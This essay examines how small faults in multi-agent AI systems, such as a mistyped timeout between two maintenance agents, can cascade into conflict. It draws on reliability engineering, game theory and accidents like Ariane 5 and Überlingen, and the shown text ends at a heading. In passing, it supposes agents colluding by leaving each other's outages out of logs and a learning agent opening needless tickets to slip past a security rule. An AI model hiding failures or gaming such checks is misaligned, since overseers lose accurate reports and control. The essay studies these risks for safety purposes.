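# How small faults in multi-agent AI systems can cascade into conflict

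## Faults, cascades and conflict: the terms and the argument

A multi-agent AI system is a group of AI agents that act in the same environment and respond to one another. An agent chooses and carries out actions towards a goal, observing the results as it goes. In a language-model agent, a large language model connected to tools makes the choices. Each agent acts for a principal, which is a person or an organisation. The agent's decision logic, either written rules or a policy learned in training, turns what it observes into choices. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reported that such groups were still fairly rare, but that their tasks already ranged from trading million-dollar assets to recommending actions to commanders in battle.

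One worry about multi-agent AI systems is that a minor defect in how an agent makes decisions could set off a chain of reactions that ends with agents working against each other, causing harm out of all proportion to the defect. An invented example can illustrate the precise terms that engineers use for the start of such a chain and game theorists use for its end.

### A mistyped number

A hypothetical company runs two online services, billing and bookings. Each service has its own maintenance agent, which the company scores on that service's uptime. Once a minute, each agent also sends the other a health check, a short message that any working process should answer. If no answer arrives within a time limit (the timeout), the sender restarts the other agent's process. The engineer who wrote the configuration file for both agents meant to set the timeout to 30 seconds but typed 3.

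For months nothing goes wrong, because answers arrive in under a second. Then one night a backup job slows both machines, and answers take eight seconds. The billing agent stops waiting after three seconds, kills the bookings agent's healthy process and restarts it. Within a minute the bookings agent does the same to the billing agent. Each restart reloads data from a database that the two services share, which slows the next answers further. Each agent also has a security rule that treats three outside restarts within ten minutes, without a maintenance ticket, as an attack and revokes the attacker's access. Before the backup finishes, each agent has locked the other out. When the billing agent actually crashes at dawn, the bookings agent, the only system that could have restarted it, no longer has access.

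Dependability engineering, the study of when people can justifiably rely on a computing system, has a name for each stage of that night. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), define a failure as the event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of the error. The 3 in the file is the fault (a configuration fault, in their taxonomy), and it lay dormant until the backup job activated it. The error is the entry in the billing agent's memory that marks the bookings agent as dead, and the failure is the kill.

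An error does not always cause a failure. Avižienis and colleagues point out that redundant parts of the system may mask it, or the system may overwrite the wrong state before anything uses it. If the billing agent had kept listening for five more seconds, the late answer would have cleared the entry.

A cascade is a sequence in which one agent's failure causes errors and failures in others. In Avižienis and colleagues' account, when system A fails, its failure reaches system B as an external fault, and the chain starts again there. The external fault can do harm only if B already has a vulnerability, an internal fault that lets the harm in. The bookings agent's vulnerability is its security rule. In security terms, an attack is a malicious external fault, and the rule has no way to distinguish one from the restarts, which were external faults without malice. Because the harm required both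 an external fault and a vulnerability, an inquiry could reasonably blame either the typing mistake or the security rule, which is also why the word "adjudged" matters.

The agents failed together because they read the same file. This is a common-cause failure, in which several parts fail at once through a shared defect or dependency. With the right timeout in one agent, the lockout would have gone only one way. The agents were also tightly coupled. Coupling is how quickly and directly a change in one part forces changes in others, and the shared database and one-minute cycle left little time for anyone to step in.

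### What "small" can mean

A fault can be small in three senses. It can be a small written error, such as a missing zero or a reversed sign. It can also be small because it is rarely triggered. Avižienis and colleagues call such faults elusive and hold that most of the faults left in large, complex software are of this kind, triggered by intricate combinations of internal state and outside requests that are rare and very hard to reproduce. Finally, a fault can be small because it does little harm in an agent on its own. For example, a single maintenance agent with a 3-second timeout, watching a server that never restarts anything, would cause some needless restarts and annoy an engineer.

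The mistyped timeout is small in every sense, but a fault can be small in one sense and not in another. A learned policy can have a defect that nobody typed and that isn't in any single line of code, yet the defect may still be harmless until a second agent reacts to it. For cascades, harmlessness in isolation is probably the sense that matters most, because a developer who tests agents one at a time will see nothing wrong.

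### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of agent groups by the agents' goals. Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate among agents with the same goal, and conflict is a failure to cooperate among agents whose goals differ but overlap. Collusion is cooperation that people did not want, such as pricing programs that keep prices high at the customers' expense. The night of restarts counts as conflict because the company scores each maintenance agent on its own service. If the company had given both agents the single goal of keeping both services up, it would be miscoordination. It would be collusion if the two agents left each other's outages out of the log so that both scores stayed high.

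Miscoordination can occur without a faulty agent, when each agent correctly follows different rules. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5, a language model now several generations old, on American driving conventions, under which cars pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle. They trained another copy on Indian conventions, under which cars pull over to the left. Together, the two failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training.

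Their broad definition of conflict covers any outcome, among agents with partly different goals, that could have been better for at least one agent without being worse for any other. By this standard, fishing crews that empty a lake are in conflict even if they never touch each other's nets. A narrower definition is more useful for tracing a fault to the harm it causes. In this sense, conflict is damaging action that agents take against one another when all of them could have avoided it and been better off. The lockout fits this definition, but the restarts do not yet, because the agents carry them out as repairs. The step from restarts to lockout is the contentious part of the argument.

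### Two games

The Prisoner's Dilemma is the standard model of agents that do badly by each doing what is best for itself. Suppose the two services share a spare server, and an agent that locks the other out can take the spare for its own service. The billing agent's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Bookings agent leaves access open | Bookings agent locks the other out |
|---|---|---|
| **Billing agent leaves access open** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
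| **Billing agent locks the other out** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The payoffs are those that the Axelrod documentation's *Background to Axelrod's Tournament* gives for political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments. If the other agent leaves access open, locking it out scores 5 instead of 3. If the other agent locks, locking scores 1 instead of 0. So both agents lock and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by leaving access open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) notes that this reasoning requires each player to know only its own payoffs. So in a single round, a false belief about the other agent doesn't change what an agent should do, because locking scores higher either way.

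Chicken is different. Two drivers head for each other and each can give way or drive on. Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, uses these payoffs:

| | Driver 2 gives way | Driver 2 drives on |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver 1 gives way** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **Driver 1 drives on** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

The maintenance agents could play this game on the morning after. Each can restore the other's access first or wait for the other to go first, and if both wait, both services go down. Chicken has two stable outcomes in which only one side gives way, and a third equilibrium in which both choose at random. With these payoffs, each driver in the random equilibrium drives on one time in ten. Giving way and driving on then both yield −0.1 on average (for driving on, 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10), and the drivers crash in one game out of a hundred.

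In Chicken, an agent's best move depends on what it expects the other to do. If two agents each wrongly predict that the other will give way, both drive on and crash. An error in the payoffs can be just as harmful. If a dropped zero makes an agent's decision logic value the crash at −1, driving on is never worse for that agent than giving way. Chicken also rewards commitment, which means binding one's future action in a way that others can observe and that is hard to undo. Clifton's example is a driver who conspicuously throws out the steering wheel, which wins the game unless the other driver has just done the same.

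### Fighting with no fault at all

Agents with flawless decision logic may also fight. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) asked why states fight when war brings losses to both sides, so that some settlement should exist that both prefer. Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 100, one has a 60 per cent chance of winning it, and war would inflict losses of 10 on each. Fighting is then worth 50 to the stronger state and 30 to the weaker, and any division that gives the stronger one between 50 and 70 is better for both than fighting. Fearon identified three things that can stop rational states from agreeing on such a division. They may have private information about their strength or resolve and a reason to misrepresent it. They may be unable to commit to keeping the bargain. Or the stakes may be indivisible, an explanation he thought less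 compelling than the others. Powell (2006) later argued that indivisibility is really a commitment problem. Clifton, who applies Fearon's list to AI systems, sets indivisibility aside on the related ground that two sides that agree on the odds can draw lots at those odds and avoid the losses of fighting.

A fight between agents therefore doesn't prove that there was a fault. A fault caused the fight only if the agents would not have fought with it corrected, and the maintenance agents would not have fought with a 30-second timeout. The two kinds of cause can also combine. The billing agent could have sent a message that its restarts were repairs, but an intruder would have sent the same message, so the bookings agent would have had little reason to believe it. This is Fearon's problem of private information with a reason to misrepresent it, and a typing mistake was enough to create it.

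### The argument in four premises

The case that small faults could cause catastrophic conflict comes down to this:

1. Faults in the decision logic of agents will survive testing.
2. Interaction between agents will amplify some of those faults.
3. Some of the amplified errors will become action against other agents.
4. Some of that conflict will escape containment until the harm is catastrophic. (Containment is any check, limit or intervention that stops a cascade before it does serious harm.)

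Premises 2 to 4 are claims about "some" cases, so the dispute is over how much gets through each step. If N faults survive testing, interaction amplifies a fraction *a* of them, a fraction *b* of those leads to conflict, and containment misses a fraction *c* of the conflicts, then the expected number of catastrophes is N × *a* × *b* × *c*. With invented values of 10,000 faults and fractions of 1 in 100, 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, the expected number is 0.001. Wide deployment might multiply the faults by a hundred, which would raise the expected number to 0.1. A critic can rebut the argument by showing that at least one of the fractions is practically zero and stays there as the number of agents grows.

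The premise about testing is the easiest to accept. Refuting it would require a method of testing or proof that finds practically every fault in decision logic, including faults that only another agent's behaviour can trigger. Current practice is far from that. Hammond and colleagues observe that developers build and test AI systems in isolation, although the systems will soon interact. Language-model agents add another difficulty. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) explain in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that a trivial change of wording can alter what an agent does, and that it may act differently under identical conditions because its output involves random sampling. An agent may therefore pass a test once and fail the same test later.

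The claim that faults amplify can be tested by measuring loop gain, the factor by which a disturbance grows on one trip round a feedback loop. If each needless restart leads to more than one further restart on average, the gain is above 1 and the trouble grows; if it leads to fewer than one, the trouble dies out. The claim would be refuted if researchers planted errors in groups of agents and the agents reliably damped them by checking what they received from each other. Reid and colleagues expect the opposite. They warn that a collection of safe agents "does not guarantee a safe collection of agents", since an agent typically treats a flawed input from a peer as sound and builds on it. Their main example is invented, so it explains the mechanism but doesn't show how often it occurs. Older studies of "normal accidents" outside AI, in which no single part explains the outcome, give the claim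 some support.

That invented case is also a good reason to doubt the third premise. A forecasting agent misreads a bar chart and reports demand for 105,000 units instead of 10,500. A procurement agent orders the materials at a premium, a planning agent rearranges the factory, and a logistics agent books a fleet of trucks. The company loses millions, but no agent acts against another. If real cascades nearly always end like this, in waste or in a standstill, the third premise fails, however much the original fault is amplified. It would also fail if agents had no means of hurting each other, for instance because nobody gave them the power to revoke one another's access. Supporters have to show that agents do mistake a malfunction for hostility and retaliate. Anthropic's experiment on agents with conflicting instructions is therefore more relevant to this premise than to the others.

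The last premise depends on what "catastrophic" means. For Avižienis and colleagues, a failure is catastrophic when its harm is orders of magnitude greater than the benefit of the service when it works. By that relative measure even a small service can fail catastrophically, and the premise is close to trivial. The worry about AI conflict concerns harm that is vast in absolute terms, such as mass deaths or the loss of systems that a society cannot do without, and that is far harder to establish. One reason to take it seriously, which Clifton gives, is that the losses from failed bargaining may grow massively with the capabilities of the parties. Evidence that containment works faster than conflict spreads would refute the premise, and so would a firm limit on what the agents control. In the case of the maintenance agents, an engineer restores their access and corrects the timeout, and the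 company loses only a morning's billing. To cause a catastrophe, the agents would have to control something irreplaceable and do the damage before the engineer could intervene.

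## Accidents in which no single part explains the outcome

Engineers traditionally judge the safety of a complicated system by estimating how often each part fails and combining the estimates into a figure for the whole. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) points out that this works only if the parts operate independently and behave in the system as they do alone, and if there are no feedback loops. The two maintenance agents meet none of these conditions. They share a database, each is harmless without the other, and every restart makes the next one more likely.

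Accidents that no single part explains also happen with much simpler machines. Leveson and Thomas describe a day in Washington State when drivers could not get their rental cars off the ferries. A local rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off, as a parked car does on a ferry. The ferries and the devices worked as designed, but the ferry system stopped until enough tow trucks arrived.

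These accidents are the main evidence from outside AI for the argument's second premise, that interaction amplifies faults. Researchers disagree about how to explain them and whether better engineering could prevent them.

### Ariane 5: a backup with the same defect

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course about 37 seconds after its main engine began to ignite, then broke up and exploded. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to the conversion of one number. Software in the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's orientation and movement, tried to convert a value related to horizontal velocity from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. The value was too large, so the conversion failed. The system then shut down its own processor, as its specification required after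 any such exception.

A backup unit running on identical hardware and software had stopped less than a tenth of a second earlier, for the same reason. By then the active unit was sending diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swivelled the nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened, and the rocket turned so sharply that aerodynamic forces tore it apart.

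The unprotected conversion was the fault. It was never triggered on the earlier Ariane 4, because that rocket's horizontal velocity never grew large enough. Ariane 5's horizontal velocity built up five times faster. The routine that contained the conversion aligned the unit before launch and had no use after lift-off. On Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight so the launch team could quickly resume a countdown after a late hold. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need this, but the engineers kept the feature so the two rockets would have the same software.

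Each decision had a reason. The engineers had found seven variables at risk of failing in conversion. They protected four and left three unprotected, partly to keep the computer's workload under 80 per cent and partly because they believed those three could not grow too large. Shutting down the processor made sense for a random hardware failure, since a healthy backup would take over. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, so nobody tested the unit against it. In 1992 they decided to use simulated units in the full system tests, in part because the real ones counted as already qualified.

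The Board blamed a habit of preparing only for random failures. A backup protects well against a worn bearing, because the bearing in the other unit is probably still sound, but it gives no protection against a design mistake that both units contain, because both receive the same input. This was a common-cause failure, like that of the maintenance agents' shared configuration file, in a system that had a backup to prevent such a loss. *An analysis of the Ariane 5 flight 501 failure* (1997) disputed the Board's emphasis on software and looked for the real causes in the engineering of the whole system.

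The shutdown destroyed the rocket, and the Board stressed that the overflow alone had not. It recommended that sensors always keep sending their best estimates.

### Why failure probabilities do not multiply

One remedy is to have someone else write the backup's software. In N-version programming, several teams write separate programs from the same specification, and the system uses the majority output. If two programs each fail on one input in 1,000, and their failures are independent, both will fail on only one input in a million. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* notes that engineers generally accept this independence for hardware that wears out, but that it does not automatically hold for design mistakes.

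Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities, in Virginia and California, each write a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They accepted each program only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 on a million further cases and compared the answers with those of a carefully checked reference program.

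Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99 per cent of the time. But in 1,255 cases two or more programs failed together, and in two of those cases eight did. If the programs had failed independently at their measured rates, there would have been only about 127 joint failures.

One of the Virginia programs failed 71 times, and two California programs failed on all 71 of the same inputs. A voting system made up of these three would have looked diverse, but on those inputs none of its programs would have been fully correct. The better of the two California programs failed 427 times. If its failures had been independent of the Virginia program's, the expected number of joint failures in a million cases would have been 0.03.

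About half of the 45 faults affected two or more programs. Knight and Leveson had told the students not to discuss the project, and the shared faults look more like shared misunderstandings than copying. People working separately seem to find the same parts of a problem hard. Four programmers, for example, assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not on a machine with limited precision. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero.

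Knight and Leveson had studied only one problem, with student programmers and programs of about a thousand lines at most. They concluded that N-version programming may improve reliability less than multiplying the versions' failure probabilities suggests, not that it is useless. Some of its proponents attacked the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson complained that critics had misdescribed their work. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli point out more generally that no experiment can justify assuming that versions fail independently at the extremely low failure rates life-critical software needs. The question has become practical again because language models have made programs easier to write, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?*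 (2026) reports that people are again experimenting with many programs written to one specification. Whether different language models make different mistakes is a separate empirical question.

The result also affects the estimate N × *a* × *b* × *c* for the expected number of catastrophes, because multiplying those fractions is valid only if each one describes the cases that got through the previous step. Suppose a company finds that its containment misses 1 in 1,000 ordinary faults. In practice, containment has to catch the faults that testing missed, and whatever hid them from the testers may hide them from containment too. If containment misses 1 in 10 of these, the expected number of catastrophes in the earlier invented example rises from 0.001 to 0.1, even though the number of faults is the same.

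### Überlingen: two sources of orders

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo jet collided near Überlingen, in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. The German air accident bureau's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (BFU, 2004) reconstructs the last minute from the flight recorders. Both aircraft were flying at about 36,000 feet under the control of a centre in Zurich, and both carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that works independently of ground control. When two aircraft get too close, their TCAS units direct one to climb and the other to descend.

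Forty-three seconds before the collision, the Zurich controller noticed the danger and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS ordered the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew obeyed. In the Tupolev, the copilot pointed out that TCAS was calling for a climb, and the pilot in command answered that the controller was guiding them down. The controller, who did not know what TCAS had ordered, then repeated his instruction, and both aircraft kept descending until they collided.

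Much had already gone wrong before the collision. The controller was alone because his colleague had gone to rest, a practice management had tolerated for years. He was working two desks on different radio frequencies, and a delayed Airbus was taking up most of his attention. He did not know that maintenance had switched off the visual conflict warning on his radar screen. The maintenance had also cut the direct telephone lines to neighbouring centres, and a controller in Karlsruhe who saw the danger two minutes before the collision could not get through.

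None of this explains why the Tupolev's crew descended when TCAS instructed them to climb. The BFU found that the aircraft's operations manual gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions, and that the international rules were incomplete and partly contradictory. The aircraft would have been at different heights if both crews had followed TCAS, with the Tupolev climbing and the Boeing descending, or if both had followed only the controller, with the Tupolev descending and the Boeing staying level. Instead, the Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both descended. This was miscoordination rather than conflict, since everyone involved wanted the aircraft to miss each other. Hammond and colleagues' simulated drivers blocked the ambulance in much the same way.

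Three months after the accident, the BFU recommended that pilots be required to follow TCAS whatever the controller says, unless doing so would be too dangerous. In 2004 it added that they should never manoeuvre opposite to a TCAS order. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets the rules of air travel, has since made it standard procedure to follow TCAS over the controller. The rule settles in advance which order pilots follow, without requiring a better controller or a better TCAS, and it gives priority to the source that coordinates both aircraft. AI agents that take instructions from several people or programs need a similar rule, and it helps only if the agents on both sides of an encounter follow it.

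### Are some accidents unavoidable?

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that certain systems are bound to have accidents, however good their parts and their operators. These systems are tightly coupled and have what he called interactive complexity, meaning that their parts affect one another in ways the operators cannot understand as events unfold. He called the accidents "normal" because they come from the nature of the system, even if they are rare. He also saw a dilemma in preventing them, because centralising control makes a system simpler but couples it more tightly, while decentralising loosens the coupling but adds complexity. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) applies Perrow's theory to AI.

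Someone looking at a group of AI agents this way would focus less on the quality of each agent than on what the agents share and how fast they react. The questions would be whether one agent's action can affect another through an unplanned route, such as the database behind the two services, and whether an engineer could work out what was happening before it was over. For the maintenance agents, the natural remedy would be to give each service its own database and run health checks less often, and improving the agents themselves would be a lower priority.

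The main reply to Perrow comes from research on high-reliability organisations, which run dangerous systems for long periods without a major accident. Williams and Yampolskiy list the traits that the organisational theorist Karl Weick found in these organisations, including redundancy, constant training (often in simulators), and a strong culture of vigilance. According to this research, the culture also resolves Perrow's dilemma. People on the spot make their own decisions, which keeps the coupling loose, but their decisions fit together because they share the same goals and habits.

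Both sides can appeal to the psychologist James Reason's "Swiss cheese" model, in which each layer of protection is a slice with holes that move and change shape. An accident happens when the holes line up so that a hazard passes through every slice. Given enough time they will line up, so Perrow is right that accidents are inevitable. But Williams and Yampolskiy report that Shrivastava and colleagues replied that this makes no practical difference if an accident would take longer to happen than the system's working life.

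That reply also shows why critics call Perrow's theory hard to test. If the theory predicts that an accident will happen but not when, no accident-free record can refute it. And a researcher who scores a system's complexity and coupling after an accident will probably find plenty of both. A fair test would score many systems in advance and then compare their accident rates. The comparative claim that tighter coupling and more complexity bring more accidents is the useful part of Perrow's theory for the argument about AI agents, because premise 2 requires only that some faults grow.

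Reason's model also has weaknesses. If the holes move independently, the chance that they line up is the product of their separate chances, but Knight and Leveson found this assumption of independence to be false. At Zurich, one night's maintenance work opened holes in two layers at once, the visual warning and the telephone lines. The model also treats a layer as something that either stops a hazard or lets it through. The controller and TCAS were both layers of protection, and the planes collided because one crew followed the controller while the other followed TCAS. The maintenance agents' security rule was also a layer, and it caused most of the harm. An engineer who applies the model to AI agents should therefore ask what each safeguard depends on and what it does when it acts by mistake.

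Everyday practice in an organisation can also move slowly away from written procedure, because shortcuts save effort and nothing bad happens. Williams and Yampolskiy describe this process, which Scott Snook, who studied such accidents, called practical drift. Zurich's night shift fits this well. One controller was enough on almost every night, and the long run of quiet nights was probably part of why managers let the practice continue.

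### Accidents as inadequate control

Nancy Leveson, who also ran the experiment on independent programs, later proposed a different account of accidents called STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). In STAMP, an accident happens when the people and programs controlling a system do not enforce the constraints that keep it safe, such as a minimum distance between aircraft. A controller is anything that issues commands and receives feedback. It acts on a process model, which is its picture of the state of whatever it controls.

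*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) uses the loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander as a worked example. The lander's software had to switch off the descent engines at touchdown, which it detected through sensors in the legs. When the legs unfolded in the air, their vibration set off the sensors. The software's process model, its representation of the craft's state, then wrongly showed the lander on the ground, and the software switched off the engines about 40 metres up. Engineers knew that unfolding the legs would cause false signals, but nobody had put this into the software's requirements. The software met its requirements and the sensors behaved as expected, so investigators looking for a broken part would find nothing, but they would quickly find the cause by looking for an unsafe command and the error in the process model behind it.

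Leveson and her colleagues built STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) on STAMP to find such problems before an accident. Its four steps apply to the maintenance agents as follows.

1. **Define the losses and hazards.** The company wants to avoid losing bookings and payments. One hazard is that a healthy service stops. Another is that a service is down and no agent can restart it.
2. **Draw the control structure.** Each agent can restart the other's process and revoke the other's access. Its only feedback is the answer to a health check and a record of restarts. No person or program watches both agents at night.
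3. **Identify the unsafe control actions.** For each command, the analyst asks when it would be dangerous to give it, to withhold it, to give it too early or too late, or to keep it in force for too long or too short a time.
4. **Identify the loss scenarios.** The analyst asks why a controller might take each unsafe action, and looks for false beliefs, missing feedback and commands that don't have their intended effect.

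The third step gives the following list, with the constraint that each entry suggests. The time limits are invented.

| Command | Unsafe when | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Restart the other process | The process is healthy but slow | Confirm a crash through a signal that heavy load cannot delay |
| Restart the other process | The last restart is still loading data | Wait until loading has finished |
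| Restart the other process | The command comes late, or never, after a real crash | Restart within five minutes of a confirmed crash |
| Revoke the other agent's access | The other agent is making repairs | Check the reason for the restarts with a source outside both agents |
| Revoke the other agent's access | Nobody else can restart the service | Give an engineer the means to restart it first |
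| Revoke the other agent's access | The command comes late, or never, after an intruder takes over the other agent | Revoke within one minute of a confirmed intrusion |
| Keep the other agent locked out | The danger has passed | End the lockout after ten minutes unless an engineer extends it |

The mistyped timeout does not appear in the table. Correcting it to 30 seconds would have prevented the trouble that night, but a heavier backup that delayed answers by 40 seconds would cause the lockout again. As the fourth step shows, the billing agent infers that the bookings agent is dead from one piece of feedback, the speed of an answer, and anything that slows the machines will corrupt that feedback. The table also requires the bookings agent to treat intrusions and repairs differently, but it cannot tell them apart. No choice of threshold solves this, because the agent needs information that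 the original design does not give it.

Leveson and Thomas, who developed STPA, claim that in every comparison with older methods it found all the accident scenarios that the others found, and many more, at much lower cost. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), which also favours STPA, calls it labour-intensive and describes its cost as the main obstacle to wider use. STPA also works from worst cases, so the table lists ways the lockout could happen but not how often it would. The analysis can help a company close off routes to conflict, but it does not supply values for *a*, *b* and *c*.

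### What carries over to learned agents

The early steps of STPA transfer easily to AI systems, because a list of losses and hazards does not depend on how a controller works inside. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies the method to the risk of people losing control of an advanced AI system. It inverts hazards to get constraints, one of which is that safeguards must always match or exceed the model's actual capabilities and autonomy. This constraint is harder to meet than to state, because the developer needs feedback that shows what the model can do at every moment.

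The later steps are harder for a learned agent because it has no written rule behind each action. After Ariane 5, the Board could identify the unprotected line of code and the flight data missing from the specification. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) explains that the control logic of a policy trained this way is spread across a neural network, so an analyst cannot isolate the reasoning behind one command. Analysing every possible situation would take far too much computation.

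Senczyszyn and colleagues replace some of the analysis with experiments. They trained a simulated drone to deliver packages in a forest, divided its mission into navigation, obstacle avoidance and landing, and planned tests of each phase under disturbances such as sensor noise, delayed controls and winds of up to 40 miles an hour. Developers then change the training to address the failures they find, and test again. The method provides no formal guarantees, and people still have to interpret the results by hand. Hazard analysis for learned agents will probably have similar limits, since a search for dangerous behaviour may miss some of it.

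A learned agent may also change after the analysis, so a constraint that engineers checked against one version may not hold for the next. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* applies STPA to a safety-analysis tool that uses a language model. The hazards it finds include unlogged calls to the model, outputs that come from different versions of the model without anyone noticing, and written principles for the model that change from one run to the next.

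Change of this kind caused problems long before language models. Williams and Yampolskiy describe "bursting" in the adaptive controllers of the 1970s and 1980s, which adjusted their own settings as they ran. Such a controller could work smoothly for a long time, suddenly start to oscillate, and then settle down again. During the smooth period, its input varied too little for it to estimate its settings correctly, so they drifted. The oscillation then supplied enough variation to correct them. Because the smooth period helped cause the failure, engineers could not treat it as proof of safety.

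The largest difference from the older accidents is that other agents adapt, whereas wind does not learn how a drone responds to it. Williams and Yampolskiy cite work by Uesato and colleagues in which deliberately chosen disturbances exposed failures that random ones would almost never have revealed. Another agent can act as that kind of disturbance without malice, by learning what works on its neighbour. In the maintenance example, the security rule ignores restarts that have a maintenance ticket. If the billing agent learns from experience, it may start opening a ticket for every restart, needed or not. The rule would then no longer catch needless restarts or an intruder who had taken over the billing agent, and the company would have to repeat its hazard analysis even though nobody had edited the rule.

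High-reliability organisations and the TCAS rule both rely on a common goal, which agents with different principals may lack. A shared culture can coordinate the crew of one ship, and pilots accept TCAS because nobody gains from a collision. The Ariane 5 and Überlingen accidents therefore support the premise that interaction amplifies faults, but they do not directly support the premise that agents will turn on one another. Whether they do depends on how an agent judges what another agent is doing and why.

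## Small faults in how agents decide about each other

An agent has the best chance of judging another agent correctly when it can read the other's decision logic. Open-source game theory studies this case. Each player submits a program that receives the other programs' source code and then chooses the player's move. If small defects can turn cooperation into conflict even here, agents that have to guess at each other's intentions are probably at least as vulnerable to them.

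### Cooperation that depends on identical code

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) builds on John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a list of instructions and a file that other programs can read. It describes a program for the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma that compares the other player's file with its own. The program cooperates if the two files are identical and defects otherwise.

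If the two maintenance agents both submit this program to decide whether to lock each other out and take the spare server, the files match, both agents leave access open, and each scores 3. Neither agent can do better by changing its program alone, because a different program would fail the comparison and the agent that submitted it would be locked out and score at most 1. Tennenholtz called this a program equilibrium. In the ordinary one-shot game, both players defect.

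Now an engineer adds a comment line to the bookings agent's file, recording the date of the last review. Computers skip comments, so the agent's instructions are unchanged. But the files no longer match, so each agent locks the other out and both scores fall from 3 to 1. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) also uses a comment as its example of a "tiny irrelevant change" that ends cooperation. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that the same thing happens when people in different communities write slightly different versions of the program.

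This fault would survive a lot of testing because it appears only when the edited program meets the original. A developer who runs either version against a copy of itself will see cooperation every time. In a footnote, Tennenholtz considered buggy programs and assumed that a syntax error brings the program's owner a very large loss, so no sensible player submits a program with one. That assumption does not cover the comment, which causes no syntax error.

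In larger groups, the extra comment leads to punishment. Tennenholtz's general program compares the other players' files with its own, in order. At the first mismatch, it helps hold that player to the lowest score the group can force on it. If the fourth of five players has the extra comment, the other four punish the fourth. The fourth player's program punishes player 1, because player 1's file is the first that differs from its own.

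### Cooperation by simulation

A sturdier program would respond to what the other program does and ignore how its code is written, so an added comment would make no difference. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposed one that cooperates outright with a small probability, ε, and otherwise runs the other player's program and copies its move. When two such programs meet, each may simulate the other simulating it, and so on, until one of the simulated copies cooperates outright. Each program in the chain then copies that move, so both players cooperate.

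With ε at 0.05, a player that always defects against this program scores 5 one time in twenty and 1 the rest of the time, for an average of 1.2. Cooperating scores 3, so the player does better by cooperating. But if someone types 0.5 instead of 0.05, constant defection also averages 3, and the program no longer deters it. If both programs store ε as a whole number, it becomes 0, and they simulate each other forever.

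Time limits create a fault much like the one in the maintenance agents' configuration file. *A failed solution to open-source game theory*, a forum post, describes a program that simulates its counterpart and copies the counterpart's move, but defects if the simulation takes more than a second. This program would cooperate with any partner it could see cooperating. But against Oesterheld's program, a chain of simulations averages 20 runs when ε is 0.05, so it may run out of time before the simulation finishes and defect as it would against a hostile partner.

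With a third player, each run of Oesterheld's program has two others to simulate, so it triggers 2 × 0.95 = 1.9 further runs on average. The loop gain is now above 1, and the simulations multiply without end. Simulating just one opponent, picked at random, stops this growth but can lead a player to punish the wrong opponent. Cooper and colleagues describe a game in which player 1 sees player 2 defect in a simulation and cannot tell whether player 2 defected unprovoked or was punishing player 3. Their solution is to give all the programs a shared source of random numbers, so that the simulations end together. This works in theory, but all the agents then depend on the same source, and a fault in it can make them all fail.

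Somewhat reassuringly, *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) proves that programs of different designs can cooperate. Oesterheld's simulating program and three programs based on mathematical proof all cooperate with one another, although none of them cooperates with Tennenholtz's. The result for one of the proof-based programs, PrudentBot, depends on a probability threshold. To avoid wasting cooperation on players that cooperate with everyone, PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it and would defect against a constant defector with at least that probability.

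Oesterheld's program defects against a constant defector 95 per cent of the time when ε is 0.05. If PrudentBot's threshold is 0.90, the two programs cooperate and score 3 each. If the threshold is 0.99, PrudentBot cannot prove that Oesterheld's program meets it, so it defects, and Oesterheld's program also defects 95 per cent of the time. With the payoffs above, PrudentBot then averages 1.2 and Oesterheld's program 0.95. An engineer who had never seen Oesterheld's program might find either threshold reasonable.

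### Cooperation by proof

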